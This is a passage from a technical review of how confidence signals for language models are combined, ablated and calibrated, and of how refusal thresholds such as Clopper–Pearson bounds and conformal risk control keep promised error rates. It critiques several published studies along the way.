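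Two signals can also be useful together when neither is useful alone. Suppose a model guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions, and a retrieved passage gives the correct answer to each. Half of the guesses are "yes", and half of the passages support "yes". Either one alone gives no information about whether the guess is right, but together they show which guesses are right. At 50% coverage, each signal scores 0 when used alone and 0.50 when measured by removal, and its Shapley value is 0.25.

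Shapley values also depend on how the developer divides the evidence. Adding a duplicate dispersion score to the system with dispersion and a verifier leaves its accuracy at 0.82 but lowers the verifier's Shapley value from 0.11 to 0.08. The two dispersion scores get 0.07 each, or 0.14 together. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that even a signal the final model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with a useful one. It therefore makes sense to treat each signal family as one unit. This also reduces the number of subsets to evaluate, from more than 500,000 for 19 separate signals to 16 for four families. For large numbers of inputs, software such as *xplainfi* (2026) averages over a random sample of orders.

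All of these figures depend on the chosen coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use the best possible selective accuracy as a reference. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, this limit is 1 when coverage is at most $a$, and $a$ divided by coverage when coverage is higher. With 60% accuracy, perfect signals could add 0.40 to selective accuracy at 50% coverage, 0.15 at 80% and nothing at 100%. A fixed coverage suits a developer who knows how often the system must answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* recommends comparing methods in general with a measure that covers all thresholds.

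### Why refitting restores calibration

The three measures work with any performance score, but if the developer refits the combining model after each removal, ECE on similar questions returns to near zero whichever signals remain.

To see why, let $X_S$ be the values of the remaining signals and $Z$ the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An ideal combining model reports

$$c = P(Z = 1 \mid X_S).$$

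Answers with $c = 0.7$ may have different combinations of signal values, but 70% of the answers with each combination are right, so 70% of the whole group are right and the confidence is calibrated. This holds regardless of the quality of the signals. With no signals, $c$ is the base rate, which is the model's overall accuracy, and is still calibrated, as with the system that always reported 0.60. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) states the general result that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it equals the expected outcome given some set of information.

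Resolution, however, depends on the signals. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) proves that more information never lowers the resolution of an ideal forecast. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) shows that an extra signal adds nothing to the ideal probabilities only if the outcome is independent of it once the other signals are known. Otherwise, the signal improves the expected value of any strictly proper score, such as the Brier score.

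The 1,000 answers from the earlier example with agreement and a verifier show both effects. The first three numerical columns assume that the developer refits the confidence model and assigns each combination of signals its true accuracy. The last column applies the same fitted probabilities to harder questions, of which the language model gets only 30% right.

| Signals kept | ECE | Resolution | Brier score | ECE on harder questions |
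|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.112 | 0.128 | 0.16 |
| Agreement | 0 | 0.092 | 0.148 | 0.18 |
| Verifier | 0 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.19 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.30 |

On data similar to the training data, fitting calibrates the confidence model, so the signals mainly affect its resolution. An experiment that removes the best signal, refits the model and reports only ECE could therefore miss the loss, because ECE doesn't measure resolution.

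Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, demonstrated this on an image classifier with 85% accuracy. They replaced every confidence value with one constant, the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 calibration images. On 40,000 other images, the constant gave an ECE of 0.002, compared with 0.026 after temperature scaling and 0.094 before any correction. But log loss was 1.45, compared with 0.57 after temperature scaling, and the Brier score rose from 0.220 to 0.275. Some of this deterioration arose because both scores cover the probabilities of all classes, and the researchers spread the remaining probability evenly over the classes that the model did not choose. They recommend always reporting a proper score alongside the calibration error.

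### When removing a signal does affect calibration

The argument assumes that the developer has enough labels, a flexible enough combining model and test questions like those in the calibration set.

With few labels, the fitted probabilities partly reflect chance. Nakkiran (2022) found in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* that deep neural networks are typically calibrated on their training data, and that their calibration error rises on new data by no more than the gap between training and test error. That gap can be large for a combining model with many weights and few labels. Removing a weak signal may then improve both ECE and the Brier score, because the model has one fewer weight to estimate. Pohle's result does not rule this out, since it covers ideal probabilities, not estimated ones.

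A small test set creates a separate problem, because measured ECE is above zero even when the confidence is exactly right. Suppose a system correctly assigns 0.60 to 100 answers, which all fall into one bin. The gap between confidence and observed accuracy will average about 0.04. With ten such answers in the bin, it will average about 0.12. A system with better signals spreads its answers over more bins, so it can have a higher measured ECE through noise alone.

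If the model is too rigid, calibration errors remain no matter how many labels it is trained on. In the example, a logistic regression without a product term has an ECE of 0.02 with both signals and zero with either signal alone, so removing a useful signal looks like an improvement when judged by ECE. The same model could not use the guess and the passage in the yes-or-no example, so a removal experiment would show no contribution from either. A developer who finds no contribution should check whether the result holds with a more flexible model.

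Signals can contribute to calibration when the questions change. On the harder questions in the table, removing both signals raises ECE from 0.16 to 0.30, because the signals respond to the extra errors while the base rate stays at 0.60. This calculation assumes that agreement and the verifier still catch the same share of wrong answers. If the verifier passes far more wrong answers, its verdict will make the system overconfident, and removing it may improve calibration. A test on familiar data cannot show which will happen.

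### Choices that change the result

Instead of refitting, an experimenter can keep the old weights and replace the signal with a fixed value. If every answer in the example is treated as having failed the verifier, the logistic regression's average confidence drops from 60% to 41% and its ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.19. Refitting it to agreement alone gives the same ranking of answers with an ECE of zero. The ECE of 0.19 helps predict what would happen if the verifier broke down in service, but it does not measure the information the verifier provides.

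Shuffling a signal's values among the answers has a different drawback. It can create impossible combinations, such as ten identical answers with high semantic entropy, and the model's output for these is arbitrary. In simulations from *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), shuffling made two strongly correlated inputs look more important than three others with the same true effect. This happened with random forests and neural networks, but not with linear models. The paper recommends alternatives such as removing the input and retraining the model.

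Removing a signal can change a system's answers as well as its confidence. If the system chooses its answer by majority vote over repeated samples, removing those samples also changes which answers it gives. Removing passages from the prompt does the same, but removing only the retrieval score leaves the answers unchanged. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* argues for judging answers and confidence together, since the choice of confidence score often affects the classifier. That is right for choosing between complete systems, but isolating a signal's contribution to confidence requires keeping the answers fixed.

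**Pooling easy and hard datasets.** Suppose a model gets 90% right on one dataset and 30% on another of the same size. A signal that only identifies the dataset has an AUROC of 0.81 on the two combined and 0.50 within each. At 50% coverage, it raises selective accuracy from 60% to 90% by refusing the whole hard dataset. This helps users who ask the same mixture of questions, but not those who ask only one kind. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven datasets with error rates from 27% to 85%, so it is essential to check its results within each dataset. Signals also need to be compared on the same questions. Ghosh and colleagues started with 1,166 questions for stated confidence and 2,451 for agreement, so they restricted their main comparison to 842.

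Picking the best signal on the test set inflates its measured performance. Suppose ten signals all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.02. The best of the ten will then appear to reach about 0.73, so comparing a combined score with it understates the gain from combining. Picking the best of several combined models on the test set has the opposite effect. The experimenter should make both choices on other data. Single signals also need the same fitting as the combination, because a signal with the wrong sign looks worse than chance until a fitted model reverses it.

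**Leaving out confidence intervals.** The removal loss of 0.02 in the first example could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, each system answers 500, and the difference between two independent accuracies near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.025. If the systems share 450 of their 500 answers, their accuracies are not independent, and the standard error is at most about 0.01. A paired bootstrap accounts for this overlap by repeatedly resampling the questions, evaluating both systems on each resample and recording the difference. To include the uncertainty from fitting, the experimenter also has to resample the calibration set and refit both models.

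Separate intervals for calibration and discrimination can show differences that don't appear in the total score. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) developed tests for both parts and applied them to inflation forecasts by professionals and consumers. The overall scores typically did not differ significantly and calibration was similar, but the professionals were significantly better at discrimination.

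## What is lost when each kind of evidence is removed?

In *Trusted Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Oehri, Conti and colleagues (2025) describe UniCR, a refusal system that uses all four signal families. They planned a removal experiment for most of its parts, which makes the paper the most direct attempt to answer this question. But it is poorly documented, so its figures need checking against other studies.

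### The evidence that UniCR combines

UniCR reduces each family to a few numbers:

- **The model's own probabilities** give a log-probability corrected for length, a summary of the token entropy, and the answer's rank among answers to earlier questions.
- **Answer dispersion** gives the agreement rate and entropy of the sampled answers. For long answers, UniCR uses the share in the largest group and how far the answers entail each other.
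- **Retrieval support** gives the share of claims that the passages support, the average of each claim's best entailment score, and the share of claims that the passages contradict.
- **Verifiers** give passes and failures from unit tests on code, a calculator on mathematics, and format checks on structured output.

The system normally generates three answers per question and retrieves five passages. It temperature-scales the logit-based signals, then combines all the signals into one probability with a logistic regression. It gives an answer only if this probability passes a threshold meant to hold the error rate at a chosen level, such as 5%.

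Oehri and colleagues tested UniCR on short questions, programming problems and long factual answers. Its ECE was 18–35% lower than that of temperature-scaled token probabilities. Compared with thresholds on entropy or logits, its AURC was 12–25% lower on questions and 9–18% lower on code. Removing parts of the system had these effects:

| Removed | Effect on refusals | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
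| Repeated answers | AURC rises 6–10%; coverage at 5% risk falls 2–4 points | ECE rises, but less than AURC |
| Verifiers, on code | Coverage falls 3–5 points | ECE rises; no figure |
| Retrieval support, on long answers | More contradictions in the answers given; no figure | Not stated |
| Token probabilities | Coverage falls modestly; no figure | ECE rises by about 0.01 |
| Temperature scaling | Planned, but the text gives no result | Planned, but the text gives no result |

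The loss from removing repeated answers was largest on questions that require reasoning. Three answers gave 80–90% of the improvement that five did. Oehri and colleagues conclude that dispersion mainly helps to rank hard cases, which is what we would expect from the refitting argument. But they don't say how much ECE rose, or whether they are comparing percentage or absolute changes.

The rise in ECE on code fits the refitting argument less well. It could mean that the researchers kept the old weights after removing the verifiers, or that they had too few labels to fit new ones. The paper does not say whether they refitted the regression.

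### Why UniCR's figures deserve little weight

UniCR can choose its answer by majority vote, so removing repeated answers may also lower its accuracy. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 68% without the vote. AURC then rises by 7% (from 0.30 to 0.32) if confidence is useless for ranking, and by 15% if the ranking is perfect. A two-point drop in accuracy could therefore account for the whole reported loss, even if dispersion contributed nothing to the confidence score. The removal results don't include the accuracy of the two versions.

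On code, UniCR counts a program as correct if it passes the unit tests, and it also feeds unit test results into the confidence score. If these are the same tests, the score is computed from the label it is meant to predict. With 60% of programs correct, such a system could answer 63% of the problems at 5% risk. To lose only 3–5 points of coverage after the tests are removed, a score based on the other signals would have to accept over 90% of the correct programs and only about 7% of the wrong ones, which is implausibly good. Oehri and colleagues may have used different tests for the two purposes, but they don't mention it.

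Retrieval support has the same problem. For long answers, the correctness label is the average degree to which the retrieved passages entail the answer's claims, with contradicted claims counting as zero. The retrieval signals measure almost the same thing, so removing them is bound to cause some loss. Neither the signals nor the label would catch a false claim that a passage supports, such as a wrong date for the Moon landing.

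The paper's reporting makes these problems hard to resolve. It refers to tables of main results and removals but doesn't include them, and it describes the models only as open. At least ten of the 60 references concern unrelated subjects such as Wi-Fi sensing, federated learning and video. The paper also cites work on uncertainty in neural-network classifiers to support its result on verifiers, but that work doesn't concern program tests. Without named models or full results, another team could not tell whether it had reproduced the percentages, so these are best treated as hypotheses to test elsewhere.

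### Removing signals from a better-documented system

Chauhan and colleagues provide enough detail to calculate the losses directly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on nine datasets: two of mathematics problems (BigMath and OpenR1-Math), two of factual questions (HotpotQA and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension (DROP), two of programming problems, and two of long answers, about rivers and edible mushrooms.

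For short answers and code, the researchers generated ten extra answers to each question. They computed measures of agreement, token probability and self-assessment, but used no retrieval. They then fitted four kinds of model to combine these measures: a tuned weighted average, logistic regression, a random forest and boosted trees. Each result is an average over 25 random splits of the data, with 70% used for fitting and 30% for testing.

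The best combining model had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of the 32 model-dataset pairs, counting the programming problems as one dataset. On the five short-answer datasets, the average gain was 0.03. The researchers picked both the best signal and the best combining model on the test data, so a developer would get somewhat different figures.

A language model graded most of the answers, which could have distorted the labels. To check for this, two people reviewed 400 short answers. The model agreed with one of them 98.8% of the time and with the other 96.2%, while the two people agreed with each other 97.5% of the time. Grading errors are therefore unlikely to explain the main results.

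The removal experiment covers the five short-answer datasets. Chauhan and colleagues tested a text-only version, which kept only signals that need no token probabilities, and a version that kept only six token-probability measures from a single answer. The full set beat the text-only version in 19 of 20 cases. They report that the text-only version beat the best individual text-only signal, also in 19 of 20 cases. This second result shows that combining text-only signals helps, but it doesn't measure the loss from removing the other signals.

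The published AUROC values give these average losses compared with the full set:

| Model | AUROC, full set | Loss without token probabilities | Loss with only single-answer token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.829 | 0.031 | 0.120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 | 0.047 | 0.182 |
| GPT-4o | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.785 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| All four | 0.819 | 0.033 | 0.090 |

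The loss from removing token probabilities is small on average but varies by task, with a mean of 0.054 on mathematics, 0.035 on DROP and 0.010 on factual questions.

Part of that loss comes from removing a different kind of evidence, the self-check. P(True) needs the probability of the word "True", so the text-only version excludes it, along with methods such as CoCoA that combine token probabilities with repeated answers. On OpenR1-Math with Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) alone has an AUROC of 0.86, and the best text-only signal has about 0.70. Removing token probabilities produces a loss of 0.117 there, the largest of the 20 in that column, and much of it is probably due to losing the self-check.

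The version that uses only single-answer token probabilities omits repeated answers and both kinds of self-assessment. This lowers AUROC by about 0.03 for the GPT models, so a developer could reasonably skip the extra sampling to save computation. For the Gemini models, the drop is 0.15. On SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC falls from 0.863 to 0.539, which is close to chance, while GPT-4o's falls only from 0.874 to 0.852.

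Chauhan and colleagues note this difference between the model families but don't explain it. One possible explanation is that Gemini 2.5 models can reason before they answer, so the probabilities of the final tokens might reflect only that the model is stating a conclusion it has already reached. A test with reasoning switched off could check this.

Removing token probabilities improved the result in one case, raising AUROC from 0.822 to 0.857 on HotpotQA with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini got only about 7% of these questions wrong, so a fitting set of 700 questions contained about 50 errors. With so few errors, a model that combines many signals can easily overfit.

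A discrepancy in the results also makes small differences unreliable. In that HotpotQA case, the best text-only signal has an AUROC of 0.828, but the best signal from the full set has 0.818. This should be impossible on the same test answers, because the full set includes every text-only signal. The full set's best signal is also lower in three other cases, by at most 0.004. The versions may therefore have used slightly different data.

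### The same signals with different fits

Chauhan and colleagues don't report ECE after removing signals, so their removal experiment can't show what happened to calibration. But they do report it for all four combining models with the full set of signals. This isolates the effect of the fit. The table averages their results over all 32 combinations:

| Combining model | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE | Highest ECE |
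|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned weighted average | 0.784 | 0.174 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.788 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.794 | 0.040 | 0.06 |
| Boosted trees | 0.781 | 0.063 | 0.13 |

Replacing the weighted average with logistic regression cut ECE to about a quarter of its previous value but hardly changed AUROC, so the earlier SimpleQA result was part of a wider pattern. The random forest did slightly better on both measures.

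The best combining model in each case had an ECE of at most 0.06, and in 29 of 32 cases it was better calibrated than any signal used alone. However, the individual signals had no calibration step, so this result shows that fitted scores are better calibrated than raw ones, but it doesn't show that combining signals improves calibration.

The choice of metric also changes the conclusion in Ding's comparison of agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence), but stated confidence had the better (lower) AURC (0.30, against 0.44 for agreement). Ranking by agreement puts repeated wrong answers near the top, where they raise AURC most.

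Averaging the ranks from all three signals gave the lowest ECE, 0.13. But averaged ranks stay centred near one half however often the model is right, so they don't estimate accuracy, and a low ECE could partly be luck. With only 50 questions, the differences in ECE could also be due to chance.

### Does the combined score work on new questions?

Chauhan and colleagues also fitted models that combine signals on one dataset and tested them on another of the same kind, such as a different set of mathematics problems. The transferred model beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and did worse in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 lower than that of a model fitted on the target dataset, and in 13 cases it was no lower.

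This is good evidence that the ranking transfers between similar tasks, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the probabilities do. GPT-4o mini gets 89% of HotpotQA right but only 8% of SimpleQA. A confidence model fitted on HotpotQA is fitted mostly to right answers, so its confidence is likely to be much too high on SimpleQA.

The researchers did not test transfer between different kinds of task or between language models, and either could be harder. The contrast between the Gemini and GPT results suggests that weights fitted to one model family's token probabilities could give misleading confidence estimates when applied to the other's.

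### BEACON and the problem of pooled datasets

BEACON, the system from Bera and colleagues, uses boosted trees to combine 31 signals from Mistral-7B, an open model, into one score. For each question, the model produces one answer from its most likely tokens, 25 sampled answers, a step-by-step answer and an answer to a reworded version of the question. Most signals measure how much these answers differ, and others use token probabilities.

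The average AUROC over five random splits was 0.812. In a separate experiment, Bera and colleagues removed groups of signals to reduce the number of model calls. The full system in this experiment had a lower AUROC, 0.789, so that is the right baseline:

| Version | Model calls | Signals | AUROC | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30 | 31 | 0.7885 | – |
| Without divergence signals | 22 | 27 | 0.7845 | 0.004 |
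| Also without step-by-step answers | 15 | 24 | 0.7792 | 0.009 |
| Core meaning signals only | 10 | 10 | 0.7655 | 0.023 |
| Four signals | 5 | 4 | 0.7795 | 0.009 |

The version with four signals appears to do almost as well as the full system with a sixth of the calls, but the order of the versions may be due to chance. The full system's AUROC ranged from 0.794 to 0.825 across the five random splits, and that range of 0.031 is larger than any loss in the table. The version with four signals also did better than the one with ten.

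Another problem with the smallest version is that its stated five model calls are too few to compute one of its signals. Two of its four signals measure semantic entropy, and one of these requires 20 separate sampled answers, according to the system's description. Either the researchers changed this signal or the stated number of calls is wrong.

A more basic problem is the pooling of seven datasets with very different error rates. From the published sizes and error rates, a signal that identified only the dataset would have an AUROC of about 0.78, almost the same as the full system's 0.789. (The sizes are themselves uncertain, because the seven datasets add up to 6,017 questions and the stated total is 7,617.)

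Bera and colleagues scaled the signals separately within each dataset. This removes differences in their averages, but other differences could still reveal the dataset. When they trained and tested the system within each dataset, AUROC was much lower:

| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC within dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 41% | 0.751 |
| PopQA | 72% | 0.713 |
| TriviaQA | 30% | 0.649 |
| MuSiQue | 85% | 0.647 |
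| Natural Questions | 81% | 0.577 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 85% | 0.563 |
| BoolQ | 27% | 0.541 |

Some of this drop may be due to smaller training sets. But the pooled AUROC is higher than the AUROC within any single dataset, which suggests that the system gains a lot from recognising the dataset. If so, removing a useful signal would reduce performance only slightly as long as the system could still identify the dataset from the remaining signals. The small losses are therefore weak evidence that the removed signals are redundant.

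The comparison with single signals is also unfair because the boosted trees could reverse a signal's direction, while Bera and colleagues scored the single signals without reversing any. They call semantic entropy the strongest single signal, with an AUROC of 0.595. But cluster entropy had an AUROC of 0.281, far below chance, and reversing it would raise this to 0.719. The combined score's lead over the best single signal would then shrink from 0.22 to 0.09.

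The reversed direction is strange because it means answers with higher cluster entropy were more often right. Pooling could explain this too, if the easier datasets produced more varied answers. The labels may also contribute, because Bera and colleagues counted an answer as right if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.85 to a reference answer's embedding. A correct but wordy answer could fail this test, so some signals may predict an answer's wording better than its truth.

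### Removing a second reading of a document

In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) tested a different kind of repeated answer. The system, ExtractConf, is used to decide whether to trust information that GPT-4o has extracted from an invoice, such as a date or tax number. GPT-4o reads the invoice twice with different instructions. In one reading, it fills in a requested field and may invent a value if the field isn't there. In the other, it lists the values it finds and may overlook less visible ones. Because the readings tend to fail in different ways, disagreement between them can reveal mistakes that repeating the same prompt might miss.

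The system combines 40 signals with boosted trees. They include token probabilities, agreement between the readings, image sharpness, the position of the text, and the results of optical character recognition (OCR), which converts the image into text. Kumar used 1,072 extracted fields for training and 267 for testing:

| Signals used | AUROC | AURC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and entropy | 0.880 | 0.076 | 0.162 | 0.180 |
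| Position in the document | 0.814 | 0.103 | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Agreement between readings | 0.828 | 0.102 | 0.186 | 0.207 |
| OCR | 0.896 | 0.079 | 0.141 | 0.197 |
| All except the second reading | 0.911 | 0.065 | 0.141 | 0.184 |
| All | 0.928 | 0.043 | 0.136 | 0.199 |

Removing the second reading raised AURC by half, from 0.043 to 0.065, and worsened the Brier score by 0.005, but slightly improved ECE. A developer who looked only at ECE would conclude that the second reading did harm.

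The ECE values are not a good measure of the evidence itself because the classifier was poorly calibrated with every set of signals. Applying isotonic regression to the full system lowered its ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 and left AUROC almost unchanged at 0.926. Kumar doesn't report the same correction for the version without the second reading. If that version's ECE fell to a similar level, the apparent advantage would disappear.

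The 0.017 loss in AUROC is also uncertain. Only about 71 of the 267 test fields were wrong, so an AUROC near 0.92 has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Testing both versions on the same fields makes the estimate of their difference more precise than this standard error suggests, but Kumar gives no interval for it.

Fitting can also improve the results from a single family. The average token log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.705. Boosted trees raised this to 0.880 using 14 statistics about token probabilities and entropy from the two readings. OCR did slightly better, perhaps because many errors came from text that was hard to read. GPT-4o can assign a high probability to a value it copied faithfully from a faulty transcription.

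Kumar's transfer test includes the calibration results missing from Chauhan and colleagues' study. On receipts from another dataset, the invoice-trained classifier had an AUROC of 0.858 without retraining. Recalibrating its scores with labelled receipts reduced ECE by 89% and the Brier score by 43%. The classifier still ranked the extracted values fairly well, but its original probabilities were poorly calibrated.

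Removing a signal did appear to harm calibration in a study of models that grade students' short answers. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) combines several confidence signals with an estimate of how ambiguous the grading decision is. Without that estimate, the gaps between confidence and accuracy were consistently larger, though still smaller than with single signals. Including the estimate improved calibration especially at middling confidence, where ambiguity was greatest.

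### The losses side by side

Two retrieval comparisons in the table serve as removal experiments because they give results with and without the retrieval signals. For Kamthan's AB-RAG, the table compares model certainty alone with the score that adds evidence agreement and retrieval variance. For Joren and colleagues, it compares the model's confidence with and without the sufficiency label. The studies use different metrics and tasks, so the sizes of the losses can't be ranked across them.

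| Study | Removed | Metric | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oehri and colleagues | Repeated answers | AURC | Rises 6–10% |
| Oehri and colleagues | Repeated answers | Coverage at 5% risk | 2–4 points |
| Oehri and colleagues | Verifiers, on code | Coverage | 3–5 points |
| Oehri and colleagues | Token probabilities | ECE | Rises by about 0.01 |
| Chauhan and colleagues | Token probabilities, including P(True) | AUROC | 0.033 |
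| Chauhan and colleagues | All but single-answer token probabilities | AUROC | 0.090 (Gemini 0.151, GPT 0.029) |
| Bera and colleagues | All but four signals | AUROC, pooled datasets | 0.009 |
| Kumar | Second reading of the document | AURC | Rises from 0.043 to 0.065 |
| Kumar | Second reading of the document | ECE | None; falls from 0.199 to 0.184 |
| *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* | Estimate of ambiguity | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Larger; no figure |
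| Kamthan | Both retrieval signals | AUROC | None; rises by 0.007–0.087 |
| Joren and colleagues | Sufficiency label, Gemini 1.5 Pro on HotpotQA | Selective accuracy at about 70% coverage | Over 5% |
| Joren and colleagues | Sufficiency label, Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue | Selective accuracy | None |

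## Does a refusal threshold keep its promised error rate?

A developer usually sets a refusal threshold to keep a promise, such as "at most 5% of the answers we give will be wrong".

### Why the best-looking threshold is optimistic

The obvious way to choose a refusal threshold is to try many on a calibration set, discard those whose observed selective risk exceeds the target, and keep whichever remaining threshold has the highest coverage. Oehri and colleagues offer this as one of UniCR's two rules.

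The method tends to pick thresholds that seem to meet the target by chance. Suppose the target is 5% and a threshold accepts 40 calibration answers. If its true selective risk is 10%, there is a 22% chance that at most two of those answers are wrong and the threshold seems to meet the target. Each further threshold the developer tries is another opportunity for this to happen.

The remedy is to compare the target with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. Most of the work on language models uses the Clopper–Pearson bound. If $k$ of $m$ accepted answers are wrong, the bound $U$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of only $\delta$:

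$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(m, U) \le k) = \delta.$$

With two errors in 40 answers and $\delta = 0.10$, the observed error rate is 5%, but the upper bound on the true rate is 12.8%. This bound is valid only for a single threshold fixed in advance. A developer who searches through $G$ thresholds can replace $\delta$ with $\delta/G$, which keeps the chance that any of the $G$ bounds fails to at most $\delta$. With 20 thresholds, the bound for the same answers rises to 21%.

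The developer then picks the lowest threshold whose bound is at most the target $\alpha$. The true selective risk will be at most $\alpha$ for at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of possible calibration sets. If no threshold qualifies, the system refuses everything.

Strict targets need many labelled answers. Even if every accepted answer is right, the bound reaches the target only when the number of accepted answers is at least

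$$\frac{\ln(G/\delta)}{-\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.10$, this gives the following minimum numbers of accepted answers, all of them right:

| Target selective risk | 1 threshold | 10 thresholds | 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 21 | 24 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 51 |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 104 |

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives the same figures of 21 and 44 for ten thresholds, and notes that reaching the minimum does not guarantee a threshold will qualify. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) avoids the penalty for searching by choosing thresholds on one set of questions and computing the bounds on another, though this splits the labels between two tasks.

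The guarantee also depends on how answers are graded. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines this for database queries, where a lenient check can accept a wrong query. A threshold set with labels from such a check limits only the errors the check detects, so the true error rate can be higher.

### Three different promises

"A 5% error rate" can refer to three different quantities. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the system answers 400 of the 1,000, including 50 that are wrong:

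| Promise | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few questions are both answered and wrong | 50 of 1,000 questions | 5% |
| Few wrong answers get through | 50 of 500 wrong answers | 10% |
| Few of the answers given are wrong (selective risk) | 50 of 400 answers given | 12.5% |

The share of all questions that a system answers wrongly equals its selective risk (the error rate among answered questions) times its coverage (the share of questions it answers). A 5% limit on this share therefore allows a selective risk of up to $0.05/0.40 = 12.5\%$ at 40% coverage, and up to 50% at 10% coverage. A system can stay within the limit by refusing more questions, even if the answers it still gives become less reliable.

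Users who see only the answers usually need the third promise, which is also the hardest to keep. If a model is wrong on a share $\mu$ of questions, even perfect confidence scores require it to refuse at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of them to keep selective risk at $\alpha$. (*Certified Against Which Oracle?* credits this limit to Kotte.) For a model that is wrong half the time and a 5% target, the minimum is 47%.

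### Which promise does conformal risk control make?

Conformal risk control sets a threshold so that the average loss on new questions stays below a target. It requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the model or the quality of its confidence scores.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to language model refusals. Their loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. If the system would give $w(\tau)$ wrong answers to the $n$ calibration questions at threshold $\tau$, the method picks the lowest $\tau$ for which

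$$\frac{w(\tau) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 allows for a wrong answer to the next question. With 999 calibration questions and a 5% target, the system may answer at most 49 of them wrongly. This limit corresponds to the first promise, because the error rate is calculated over all questions, including refused ones. The promise holds only on average over calibration sets, so a particular set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds the target.

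The proof requires a loss that never increases as the threshold rises. This loss meets that condition because a higher threshold can turn a wrong answer into a refusal but cannot create a new wrong answer. Selective risk can increase, because a higher threshold may remove a right answer and leave the wrong ones. If a system gives ten answers and one is wrong, refusing one of the right answers raises selective risk from 10% to about 11%. Angelopoulos (2026) warns that the original method can fail arbitrarily badly for such losses in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*.

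Angelopoulos extends the method to selective risk by making the target slightly stricter. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the result changes when one calibration example is left out. In an image classification test with 1,000 calibration images, the adjustment was only 0.006, and it raised selective accuracy from just under the intended 90% to just over it. The developer has to estimate the adjustment by resampling the calibration set. Angelopoulos does not prove that this estimate is reliable, leaving that to future work.

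Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a weaker guarantee that holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. Their method requires every stricter threshold to meet the target too, which rules out a threshold that passes by luck while stricter ones fail. With a 15% target, average selective risk was 14.3% on CoQA (conversational questions) and 13.8% on MedMCQA (medical questions). These averages are so close to the target that the risk may well have exceeded it with some calibration sets. The system answered 46.2% of the CoQA questions and 58.7% of the MedMCQA questions, about six and seven percentage points more, respectively, than with a cautious confidence bound.

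Other conformal methods offer a different guarantee, that a set of candidate answers will contain the right one. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested a refusal rule based on such sets, with a 10% limit on selective risk and inputs that differed from the calibration data. This rule answered more inputs than any other, but its selective risk was 24.5% with one model and 12.1% with another.

### The threshold printed in UniCR

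UniCR's second rule is meant to be conformal. Oehri and colleagues take the confidence $c_i$ of each wrong answer in the calibration set and compute

$$\tau = 1 - \text{Quantile}_{1-\alpha}\bigl(\{1 - c_i : \text{answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}\bigr).$$

The system answers when its confidence is at least $\tau$. The two subtractions cancel, so $\tau$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of confidence among wrong answers. Only about a share $\alpha$ of wrong answers fall below $\tau$, so the system still gives about $1-\alpha$ of them.

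For example, suppose ten wrong answers have confidences $c_i$ of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and let $\alpha = 0.1$. The values of $1-c_i$ are the same ten numbers, and their 90% quantile is the ninth, 0.85. The threshold is therefore 0.15, and nine of the ten wrong answers pass.

The correct version takes the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of $c_i$ directly and answers only when confidence is above it. The threshold is then 0.85, which lets through one of the ten wrong answers. With so few examples, a guarantee for new questions requires the slightly stricter threshold of 0.95. A new wrong answer is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the confidence ranking, so it ranks above all ten old ones with probability 1/11, or 9%.

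Oehri and colleagues state that their method controls selective risk, but even the corrected formula makes only the second promise. Suppose it lets through 10% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones:

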